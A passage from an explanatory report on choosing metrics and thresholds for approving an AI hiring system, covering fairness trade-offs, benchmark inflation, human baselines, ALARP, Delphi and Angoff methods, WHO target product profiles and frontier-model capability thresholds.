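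Accuracy is a poor metric here because it counts all errors equally. In medicine, a missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and some anxiety. One remedy is to multiply the number of more serious errors by a weight. Suppose that, on the same batch of applications, system X wrongly rejects 10 qualified people and forwards 60 unqualified ones to be read, while system Y wrongly rejects 20 and forwards 20. If all errors count equally, Y is better, with 40 errors to X's 70. If a wrongful rejection counts as five wasted readings, X is better, with 110 points to Y's 120. The systems tie at a weight of four, and X is better at any higher weight. Statistics can't determine whether a lost chance of a job is worth three wasted readings or five, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people object to putting such different harms on one scale.

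Combining metrics hides the same judgment in a formula. Two of the commonest metrics are precision, the share of applicants passed to recruiters who are qualified, and recall, the share of qualified applicants who get passed on. Developers often merge them into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall. But the first rejects 40 of every 100 qualified applicants and the second rejects 10, a difference that matters a great deal to applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see good reasons to report metrics separately, though they point out that whoever sets a threshold for each must still weigh them against each other. Separate thresholds still help the panel, because its members can debate "at most 10 in 100" much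 more easily than 0.72.

Choosing the test data also involves judgment, because deciding which groups it must represent properly affects whose bad treatment testers could detect. Testers usually try to match the test set to the real population, but they can only match the characteristics they have thought of, and the set may include few people with a particular combination of them. In a test set of 1,000 qualified applicants, if 10% are disabled, 20% are over 55 and the two are unrelated, only about 20 people are both. A system could treat those 20 badly without much effect on the figures for disabled people or for older people.

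Medical researchers also often have several images from one patient. If some are used for training and others for testing, the test is a less reliable guide to how the system will do on new patients. The hiring system has the same problem with people who apply for several posts, so the panel should ask testers to put all of a person's applications in either the training set or the test set.

Correct answers are also harder to establish for hiring than for melanoma. A laboratory can usually settle whether a mole is cancerous, but nobody can test whether someone would have been good at a job they never got. The panel has to rely on somebody's opinion of who is qualified, and if it uses past recruiters' judgments, a system that copies their prejudices will appear to perform very well.

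The Act gives providers little help with these choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read "accuracy" in Article 15 as how well the system performs its intended task, not a particular statistic. Providers must list and justify their metrics and state how accurate the system is for relevant groups, but neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric or the form a justification should take. European standards bodies were drafting a standard on accuracy in early 2026, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and not the hard judgments.

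Schnurr (2025) wants more guidance than that. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, he proposes common templates for each area of use, with metrics, testing procedures and test sets that providers could choose from. He wrote the paper for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft as well as regulators, and companies would welcome the predictability. Applicants could also benefit, because two hiring tools are much easier to compare when they are tested in the same way. But providers could choose the options that make their systems look best. A template would be more useful if the panel started from it and added whatever was missing.

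### Asking for the impossible

Metrics that are each sensible can be impossible for any system to satisfy together. Fairness metrics are the best-known example, and the panel could choose such a combination without realizing it.

Suppose that applicants fall into two groups, A and B, and that 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified by the panel's definition. The difference could come from who applies rather than from talent, for example if a job centre sends all its clients in group B to apply, suitable or not. The panel wants the system to work equally well for both groups, so it asks for 80% precision and a 20% miss rate (the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects) in each. One member also wants the two groups to have similar chances of reaching a recruiter, so the panel also requires their selection rates (the share of each group's applicants passed on) to differ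 by at most 4 percentage points.

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the first two requirements already determine everything else:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants passed on (80% of them) | 400 | 240 |
| All applicants passed on, if 80% are qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Unqualified applicants passed on | 100 | 60 |
| All unqualified applicants | 500 | 700 |
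| False-positive rate (unqualified applicants passed on ÷ all unqualified) | 20% | 8.6% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The selection rates differ by 20 percentage points, but the panel allowed a difference of at most 4. More data or a better model would not close the gap, because even a system that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

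Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

The equation follows from counting. The qualified people the system lets through make up *p* × (1 − miss rate) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − precision)/precision gives the share of the group who are unqualified but let through, and dividing by 1 − *p* turns that into a share of all unqualified people, which is the false-positive rate. For group B this is 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.086. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but a different *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no mistakes. The same counting gives a selection rate of *p* × (1 − miss rate)/precision.

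Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) had independently reached a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a hiring score of 7, or any other score, means the same chance of being qualified in either group. If the groups differ in the share of people who are qualified, the average score cannot be equal across groups for both qualified and unqualified people.

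These proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool some American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county and found that both claims were accurate. Because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, the error rates had to differ if the labels were equally reliable. Each side had a reasonable definition of fairness, and they could not settle the argument with data because nobody had agreed on a definition before the courts began using the tool.

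The hiring panel has slightly more room than the table suggests, because deployment criteria are usually limits rather than exact values. If precision must be at least 80% and the miss rate at most 20%, the system must pass on at least 400 people from group A, and therefore at least 360 from group B to keep the selection gap within 4 points. It can pass on no more than 375 from B without breaking the precision limit, so it can pass on at most 415 from A. Together, these three moderate-looking limits require a precision of at least 96% in group A and a miss rate of at most 4% in group B. If the panel also insisted on equal miss rates, the selection gap could not fall below 10 points.

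The panel therefore has to give something up, and it should know what it would lose under each option. If it keeps the first column of the table and raises group B's selection rate to 46% with the same miss rate, precision in group B falls to 52%, so nearly half the people sent to recruiters from that group would be unqualified. If it keeps precision at 80% and cuts group A's selection rate to 34%, the system must reject about 46% of the qualified people in group A. The third option is to drop the limit on the selection gap.

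Sources disagree about whether to drop the requirement for equal selection rates. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) calls equal rates unsatisfactory if the groups really do differ. Chouldechova considers them well suited to employment, where an employer may want, or be legally required, to hire in equal proportions. The choice depends largely on how far the panel trusts its figure of 30%. Precision, miss rate and false-positive rate all rely on someone's judgment of who is qualified. If the recruiters who made those judgments undervalued group B, all three metrics inherit the bias, but the selection rate does not, because testers only have to count who got through. A panel that doubts the judgments therefore has a good reason to keep some limit on the selection gap and relax another requirement.

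The choice of metric also depends on whom each kind of mistake harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-positive rates matter most when the decision is whether to detain someone, since a false positive means locking up a person who would not have offended. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal miss rates may matter more. The hiring system is closer to the screening test. A false positive takes a few minutes of a recruiter's time and gives an applicant an undeserved chance, whereas a miss may keep someone from getting a job.

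Developers can even out error rates by using a different cut-off score for each group. The same book simulates 20,000 people in two groups with the same 50% and 30% shares. Lowering the second group's cut-off brings its false-positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's, and its miss rate to 26.6%. By Chouldechova's equation, precision in that group is about 54%. Two applicants with identical scores could also get different answers because of their group. Some panel members will find this unacceptable, and the law may forbid it.

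Before the panel votes on a list of metrics, it should ask a statistician to run this arithmetic with rough estimates of how many people in each group are qualified. This takes an afternoon. Otherwise, the panel could spend two years waiting for a system that cannot exist or, more likely, the employer would discover the contradiction late and quietly ignore the most inconvenient criterion.

### Metrics that measure the wrong thing

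Even a consistent list of metrics can fail if one of them doesn't measure the concern it was meant to address. Holmes and colleagues give the example of ranking candidates for Rail Operations Controller by skills that have little to do with handling disruption on the railway, which is much of the job. The ranking could predict those skills very accurately and still put the wrong people at the top.

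A metric can also improve without any benefit to the people it concerns. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows this for false-positive rates. In the table above, the system forwards 100 of group A's 500 unqualified applicants, or 20%. Suppose the employer then advertises more widely, and the system rejects 500 new applicants from group A who are all obviously unsuitable. The rate drops to 100 in 1,000, or 10%, although the system treats the original applicants exactly as before. Making predictions worse can sometimes lower the rate too. The panel should therefore fix the population when it chooses the metric, and look at the underlying counts as well as the percentage.

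### Metrics that people learn to beat

If a product's release depends on a metric, its developer will work to improve that metric. This is partly intended, since the panel wants the developer to work hard at reducing wrongful rejections. It becomes a problem when there is an easier way to get a good score. If the only criterion were that the system rejects at most 10 in 100 qualified applicants, the developer could make it pass everyone on to the recruiters, so that it rejected no one. Requiring a minimum precision as well prevents this, which is another reason to choose metrics in pairs.

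Scores on small public tests are especially easy to inflate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer that trained its models on similar material could raise the score considerably, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that six years of results, and similar trends in other data, support exponential growth in time horizons. That is a good defence of the trend, but it wouldn't help a panel much, because the panel has to judge one system on one set of results, with no long history to correct the error if training has inflated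 them.

### Metrics that wear out

A test can also become too easy to be informative. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 99.95% in early September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. If a panel had chosen this test in the spring to detect when models reached some distant level of ability, the test would have stopped distinguishing between the best models about half a year later.

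The perfect score also came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model. Its best score was 62.7% on the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on the adapted set-up, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The model would therefore meet a criterion of "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" on the adapted set-up but not on the standard one.

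ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard set-up compares all models under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI defends the adapted version as closer to how its products run. That argument is mostly right for a deployment decision, although OpenAI benefits from it. The panel wants to know about the system that applicants will face, so its criterion should specify that system's settings and tools. If the developer later changes them, the old result no longer applies.

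A test's results become less precise as a model comes close to solving all of its tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so much of the test that few hard tasks remained to locate its limit. If a rule had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, nobody could have determined from this result whether to apply them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

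Adding harder tasks helps, but it slightly changes the metric. After changing its set of tasks and its testing software, METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The new figures differed from the old ones, though they generally lay within the old margins of error. A threshold set on the old test might therefore need adjusting for the new one, and whoever adjusts it can bias the result.

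A score on a fixed collection of puzzles becomes less informative as models master the puzzles. The hiring panel's metric, the rate of wrongful rejection among this year's applicants, avoids this problem because new people apply every year, and if every system eventually meets the limit, the panel has got what it wanted. The test applications can still become outdated. If applicants start using AI to write their letters, a system tested on letters from three years ago may behave quite differently on new ones. The panel should therefore define its metrics on current applicants and let testers collect a fresh batch of applications, while keeping the definition of each metric the same.

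### Models without a fixed use

This approach only works if the panel can say what the system is for, and nobody can say that about general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The same model might screen job applications and draft tenancy agreements, and its developer doesn't know most of its future uses when training begins. Without a known use, the panel can't choose a population to test on or decide which errors matter most. A miss rate for "qualified applicants", for example, can't be used to assess a tenancy agreement. At that stage developers can only measure general ability, on tests like ARC-AGI-3, and a perfect score there is no evidence that a model will treat applicants with foreign diplomas fairly.

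Bachmann and colleagues' proposal to authorise each use separately matters most here. They treat each decision as completely independent of the others, so the hiring panel could ignore that the underlying model also writes poetry. The panel would set criteria for screening applications and test the whole system, including the employer's instructions to the model and the screens that recruiters see.

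This is the right starting point, because it gives the panel back the information it needs to choose metrics. But full independence would be very expensive. If an employer uses one model to screen applications, write job advertisements and answer applicants' questions, three panels would repeat much of the same work, and a country with thousands of employers would need thousands of panels. Bachmann and colleagues adopt full independence only "for now", as a simplifying assumption. Panels could share test results on matters that hardly vary with the use, such as whether the model leaks personal data, and focus on what differs. One panel could also set criteria for a class of similar uses, if the applicants and jobs were similar enough for the same metrics to make sense.

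Authorising each use separately doesn't address some dangers. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, refusing to authorise that use won't stop the attack, because the attacker won't apply for authorisation. For such abilities, the model itself should have to meet criteria before anyone outside the developer can use it.

Uses also change without anyone deciding to change them. The rail operator's system includes a chatbot that HR staff can question about candidates to support their own judgment. When they are busy, somebody will ask it which of two people to hire, and if the answer seems sensible, they will ask again. The panel authorised a tool for looking things up, but after a few months the operator is using it to make hiring decisions, and nobody chose a metric for that use. So an authorisation should name the system and state what people may do with it, and the operator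 should keep a record of what they ask it.

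## Setting the thresholds

Once the panel has chosen a metric, it needs to set a threshold. A limit of 10 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants, for example, is hard to defend over 8 or 15. The panel can justify a number by comparing the system with people, by weighing the costs of its errors, by ruling out some level of harm whatever the benefits, or by requiring the developer to reduce errors as far as is reasonable. These approaches can give very different thresholds for the same system.

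### Comparing the system with people

The obvious benchmark is the performance of the people who do the job now. Suppose the employer rechecks a batch of last year's applications and finds that its recruiters wrongly rejected 12% of the qualified applicants. If the AI system must do no worse than the recruiters, the threshold is 12%.

The employer might ask for a margin of 2 points because the system is much faster. Raising the limit from 12% to 14% means the system could wrongly reject 200 more of every 10,000 qualified applicants. A margin can be reasonable if applicants get something in return, such as an answer in two days instead of six weeks. But a margin is a poor way to allow for noisy test results, because a larger sample reduces the noise without lowering the standard.

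Margins can also accumulate. If the employer replaces the system every few years and allows each new one to be 2 points worse than the last, the third system may wrongly reject 18% of qualified applicants, a rate nobody agreed to. The panel can prevent this by keeping the recruiters' original 12% as the benchmark.

Comparing the system with recruiters is easy to explain and reflects the employer's choice between them. But many organisations have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. A system can also pass while repeating the faults of current practice. If recruiters wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants in one group and 20% in another, a system with the same error rates would meet the "no worse than people" standard.

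Eye screening in Britain shows how hard it can be to compare AI systems with people. People with diabetes regularly have their retinas photographed, and trained graders look for damage that could lead to blindness. Several companies sell AI systems that could replace the first human grader. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) compares these systems with human graders on sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that a test catches, and specificity, the share of people without it that a test clears. In an English study, three systems matched human graders across age and ethnic groups on sensitivity for disease serious enough to need referral, but all three had lower specificity.

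Whether those three systems are "as good as people" depends on the metric. As with melanoma, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, so there is a good argument for giving priority to sensitivity. But false alarms at a national scale could cancel out the savings that made the software attractive. In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading, although the new review had concluded that some systems were good enough to try out in real clinics (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

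The panel must also decide which people to compare the system with. In England, a second grader checks every image that the first grader finds abnormal or unreadable, plus a random 10% of the normal ones. Software that matches the first grader is good enough only if the second grader keeps checking. Likewise, if a manager used to review the rejected applications and reinstate a few, the benchmark should be the recruiters and the manager together.

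### Whether machines should have to do better

Many people think a machine should have to do better than a person. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people about the traffic risks they would accept, asking some about human-driven cars and others about self-driving ones. To be equally accepted, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

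Medical staff gave a similar but milder answer. Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) surveyed employees of a Copenhagen radiology department after a new AI tool for reading knee X-rays had made its first mistake there (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*). On average, the employees would accept an error rate of 11.3% from a human but only 6.8% from AI.

The hiring panel would set a threshold of about 7% if it tightened the recruiters' 12% in the same proportion as the radiology staff did, or 2.4% to 3% if it followed the survey on cars. Neither figure transfers well to hiring, and the gap between them suggests that people have no settled ratio in mind. These questions also let people demand a high standard without considering what happens if no system meets it. Suppose the best system anyone can build wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants. A threshold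 of 7% would keep it out of use and leave the job to recruiters who wrongly reject 12%, which means 400 more wrongful rejections per 10,000 qualified applicants. Some respondents might choose a different number if they were told this.

There are still sensible reasons to require a system to do better than recruiters, not just match them. A recruiter who undervalues foreign diplomas harms the applicants in one pile, while a colleague may judge those in another pile fairly, but a system with the same fault applies it to everyone. If several employers buy the same product, each will misjudge an applicant in the same way. Systems also tend to do somewhat worse in use than in tests, because applicants and jobs change. These reasons support a threshold a few points below 12%, but it would be hard to justify 2.4% on the same grounds.

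### Weighing the costs of errors

The panel could instead ask how many errors the system's benefits are worth. Suppose the system saves the employer €600,000 a year, that 10,000 qualified people apply each year, and that the panel puts the harm of one wrongful rejection at €2,000. The saving then makes up for 300 extra wrongful rejections, or 3 points, so the highest acceptable rate is 15%. In general,

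threshold = current rate + yearly saving ÷ (harm of one wrongful rejection × qualified applicants per year).

If the panel puts the harm at €6,000, the threshold falls to 13%.

This method lets everyone see where the number came from and dispute a particular part of it. But the result depends heavily on the €2,000, which is a value judgment. The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The employer keeps the €600,000, while 300 applicants lose their chance of a job and get nothing. The panel could reasonably refuse to count the employer's savings unless some of the money benefits applicants, for example by paying for a second reading of rejected applications.

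*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found few systematic attempts by regulators in other industries to weigh costs against benefits when deciding what risk is acceptable. One exception is in shipping, where regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue is a crude measure of benefit even for transport. In hiring, it would count what the employer gains but leave out the effects on applicants.

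### An absolute limit

Some harms may be unacceptable however large the benefits. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators treat as unacceptable any risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year. The hiring panel could, for example, require that the system never wrongly reject more than 15% of the qualified applicants in any group, however much it saves.

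A limit like this protects people even when a cost calculation would justify sacrificing them, and it doesn't depend on how well recruiters do now. Its weakness is that regulators need some basis for choosing the number. Some have looked at the risks people already accept in everyday life, such as driving, but people may put up with those risks because they have little choice. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied the limits of other industries or countries. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Differences in the benefits of the activities can hardly explain a factor of 100,000.

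The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total is almost the same, but a launch company can now accept more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from gas.

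An overall limit for the hiring system would allow the same kind of trade. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 qualified applicants are nurses. If the system wrongly rejects 30% of the nurses and 5% of everyone else, it makes 600 + 400 = 1,000 wrongful rejections, which exactly meets a 10% limit. If the panel would find 30% intolerable for nurses, it needs a separate limit for each type of job.

### As low as reasonably practicable

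A fixed threshold gives the developer no reason to improve a system that already meets it. British safety law deals with this by requiring organisations to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The idea comes from a 1974 act, and nuclear, space and shipping regulators have since adopted it.

The usual version has two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and if the risk is below the lower limit, nobody has to do anything more. Between the limits, the organisation must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be, in the traditional phrase, "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

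Suppose the hiring panel sets its upper limit for wrongful rejections at 12% and its lower limit at 4%, and the system wrongly rejects 9% of qualified applicants. A second check on borderline cases would lower this to 8% for €100,000 a year. With 10,000 qualified applicants a year, the check would spare 100 people at €1,000 each. The panel values avoiding each wrongful rejection at €2,000, so the developer has to add the check. Lowering the rate further, to 7.5%, would cost €2 million and spare 50 people at €40,000 each. That is 20 times the value the panel set, so the developer can stop at 8%.

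Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it can stifle innovation. The vagueness is a serious problem for a group that wants to commit in advance, because someone has to decide after the results are in which costs are grossly disproportionate. The panel can settle most of this beforehand by fixing the €2,000 and a multiple, such as five times, above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. The developer would still have an incentive to exaggerate its costs, so somebody independent should check them.

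Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. On paper this is stricter than ALARP, since it doesn't mention cost.

For the hiring system, the comparison with recruiters sets a good ceiling, because it would be hard to justify giving applicants worse odds than they have today to save the employer money. The other approaches can then justify a number below 12%, and separate limits for groups and types of job, where matching current practice isn't good enough.

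### Getting a number from nine people

Members who agree on an approach can still disagree about the number, and if they simply discuss it around a table, the first figure anyone mentions tends to pull the others towards it. The Delphi survey is a way to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. A facilitator sends every member the same question and the same background facts, such as the recruiters' 12%.
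2. Each member privately sends back a number and the reasons for it.
3. The facilitator circulates all the numbers and reasons without names.
4. Members reconsider and answer again.
5. The rounds stop when the answers meet a rule fixed at the start, or when they stop changing.

Suppose the nine first answers are 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 15. The member who wrote 3 explains that some applicants have been out of work for years and may not apply again. The member who wrote 15 had assumed that a recruiter would look at every rejection, and changes the answer to 10 on learning that nobody will. Two others lower their answers after reading about the long-term unemployed. The panel still has no single number, but its members now disagree about values rather than facts. Bachmann and colleagues suggest combining such answers using rules based on the median, the middle answer, which one extreme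 member can hardly shift.

In a Delphi survey, members are supposed to change their answers because they have read a good argument. They may also do so because they are tired of the survey or don't like being the odd one out, and the final numbers look the same either way. Dissatisfied members may drop out between rounds, which makes agreement look stronger than it is. The facilitator should therefore report who left and what they had answered.

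Medical schools often use a different technique, the Angoff method, to decide how many questions a student must get right to pass. The American testing researcher William Angoff described it in 1971. The judges first agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. For each question, every judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer it correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each question. With three questions and average estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the borderline candidate would be expected to score 2 out of 3, so that is the pass mark. Many examiners add a second round, in which judges see how real candidates did and can revise their estimates.

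The hiring panel could adapt this by reading 100 applications from qualified people. For each one, members would estimate how often a barely acceptable screener would wrongly reject it. Suppose 60 are straightforward and the members say 2%, 30 come from people with unusual careers and they say 15%, and 10 are very hard to judge and they say 40%. The total is

60 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.40 = 9.7

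wrongful rejections, or about 10 in 100.

This method is attractive for a panel with lay members because people who can't say whether 10% is a good rate can often say whether turning away a particular nurse with 15 years' experience would be excusable. But it assumes that the judges agree on what a borderline case looks like and can turn that into probabilities, which even experienced examiners find difficult.

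It also assumes that whoever takes the test finds the same things hard as the judges do, and AI systems often don't. A hiring system could get nearly all the difficult cases right but reject 12% of the straightforward ones because of how their dates are formatted. It might still meet the overall limit of 10 while making mistakes that no member would excuse. The panel could set a separate limit for the straightforward cases. The same assumption causes trouble when a chatbot "passes" a medical licensing exam. Examiners chose the pass mark on the understanding that a person who can answer those questions also has many skills the exam doesn't test, which may not be true of a chatbot.

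Health researchers have applied versions of Delphi to AI products. Nobody seems to have used the Angoff method to set a deployment threshold for an AI system, though a panel could try it in a day.

### Targets for products that don't exist yet

The closest working precedent for the hiring panel's task is the target product profile used in medicine. It lists what a future drug, test or device must be able to do, usually with a minimum and an optimum for each feature. Drug companies first wrote these profiles for their own projects. Governments and charities now publish them to tell manufacturers what they need, often for diseases that companies would otherwise neglect.

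WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) is a good example, partly because it covers AI software that reads chest X-rays. Screening tests pick out people who should have a more expensive test to confirm whether they have tuberculosis (TB). WHO set accuracy targets for three kinds of screening test:

| Kind of test | Minimum | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate test used alone | 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
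| Sensitive test combined with a second screening test | 90% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 85% specificity |
| Highly specific test used alone | 60% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 70% sensitivity, 98% specificity |

WHO derived these figures from two goals. The whole process should find at least 60% of the people who have TB, and about 5% of those sent for the confirmatory test should have it, because the confirmatory tests have been evaluated on groups with about that rate of TB. Modellers then worked out the accuracy needed to meet both goals. The minimum figures are for populations in which 1% of people have TB, and the optimum figures are for populations in which 0.25% do.

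Anyone can roughly check the first row. If 10 of 1,000 people have TB, a test with 90% sensitivity finds 9 of them. With 80% specificity, it also flags 198 (20%) of the other 990. So 9 of the 207 people flagged have TB, or 4.3%. This is slightly below the goal, presumably because WHO chose round numbers.

The modelling also showed that no test in the model could meet both goals in populations where only 0.1% of people have TB. The hiring panel would benefit from knowing which of its goals are unattainable before it votes. WHO also made an exception for the highly specific test, whose minimum version finds only 50% of cases, because a cheap version could reach people who are not currently screened. The group lowered its standard for an option it liked. That would look suspicious if a manufacturer had already built the test and missed the target, but it is easier to defend when there is no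 particular product to favour.

WHO asked its expert group to score each proposed feature from 1 to 5 and required 80% agreement, which would take eight votes in a panel of nine. There was only one round, so members could not revise their scores after seeing each other's, which is why WHO calls the process "Delphi-like". The group settled the remaining disagreements through discussion, invited public comments for a month, and held a final three-day meeting.

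A WHO profile tells manufacturers what to aim for but, unlike the hiring panel's thresholds, doesn't bind anybody. WHO describes its criteria as "indicative rather than absolute", and a test that misses one can still win approval if it does well on others. The hiring panel could borrow the two-column format and make only the minimum binding. With a minimum of 12% and an optimum of 5%, the developer would know what it must achieve and what the panel hopes for, and the panel wouldn't have to guess exactly what is possible.

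The same method is now being applied to AI. *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software* (Macdonald, Dinnes and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for writing a profile for AI in English diabetic eye screening. The researchers first collect the features that a profile should cover, then interview patients, clinicians, managers and regulators, and draft a specification for each feature. Finally, they put the draft to more than 100 people in a Delphi survey of at least two rounds. Participants who don't feel able to judge a technical item can skip it or name a group they would trust to decide it.

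An item passes the survey if more than 70% of respondents give it 4 or 5 out of 5, and fewer than 15% of each group give it a 1. The second condition prevents a large group from outvoting a small one that strongly objects. Developers take part because patients might otherwise ask for something impossible, such as software that never misses a case. Existing software falls well short of that. In one large British study, a system caught 95.7% of the cases that needed attention, but cleared only 54% of the rest.

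Including developers in the survey also gives them some power. If two of ten developers who respond give an item the lowest score, that is 20% of their group, and the item goes back for revision. But they have no vote at the final meeting, where an item needs more than 70% support. On a panel of nine, that would be seven votes, the same majority suggested earlier for the hiring panel.

The team expected to finish the survey in July 2024. It had very little to copy. In *Target product profiles for digital health technologies including those with artificial intelligence*, Macdonald, Hogg and colleagues (2025) found 14 profiles for digital health products. Only one was specifically for an AI device, and its writers had adapted it from a general one. Only 8 of the 14 covered how accurate a product's diagnoses should be, and none reported involving patients. So the precedent shows that groups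 can agree on numbers before a product exists, but it offers much less evidence that the people affected can help choose them.

### Risk and capability thresholds for frontier models

The hiring panel can set a limit on harm directly because wrongful rejections are common enough to count. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also worry about harms that have never happened, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon. Testers can't measure the rate of such an event.

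Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of threshold. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the model needs stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. Testers can check for an ability fairly directly, but it is only a rough guide to risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

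A company can use a risk threshold to set capability thresholds. It decides how much risk it will accept, maps the steps that lead from a model's abilities to the harm, and works out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Suppose analysts expect five groups a year to attempt a biological attack with the model's help. To keep the added risk below 1 in 10,000, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 50,000. If the real number of groups is 50, the permitted increase falls to 1 in 500,000. Testers also have to decide what score on a biology test corresponds to the permitted increase. The calculation makes people state their assumptions, but the final figure is not very reliable.

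For that reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when they decide. Risk thresholds are still useful because they let companies treat different dangers consistently, since a death from a cyberattack counts the same as a death from a pathogen. They also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a worrying estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But a company that can't move the limit can lower the estimate instead, which is easy when the estimate rests on expert guesses. One remedy is to have a different outside assessor estimate each step of the attack, so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate.

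The wording of a risk threshold needs as much care as its level. If a model makes an existing danger worse, the threshold should limit the absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be a catastrophe, while a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks would be less than one extra death a year. The company must also state the baseline for measuring the increase. If the baseline is a world in which competitors have already released similar models, almost any release looks harmless, and every company can make the same argument.

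When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds, but no frontier developer appeared to have set a clear limit on risk. OpenAI called its thresholds risk thresholds, but defined them by what a model could do. The versions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 still relied mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's, for instance, required strong safeguards before release once a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

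The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk for each serious danger. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. Each company decides which tier is acceptable and justifies its choice. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to decide, because most of the people who would bear the risk are not the company's customers.

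## Combining conflicting views into one set of criteria

The nine members now have a list of possible metrics and nine opinions about every threshold. They need a rule for combining these into one set of criteria. Social choice theory, which Bachmann and colleagues draw on, studies such rules. Its researchers define the properties a good rule should have, then prove which rules have them and which combinations of properties no rule can have.

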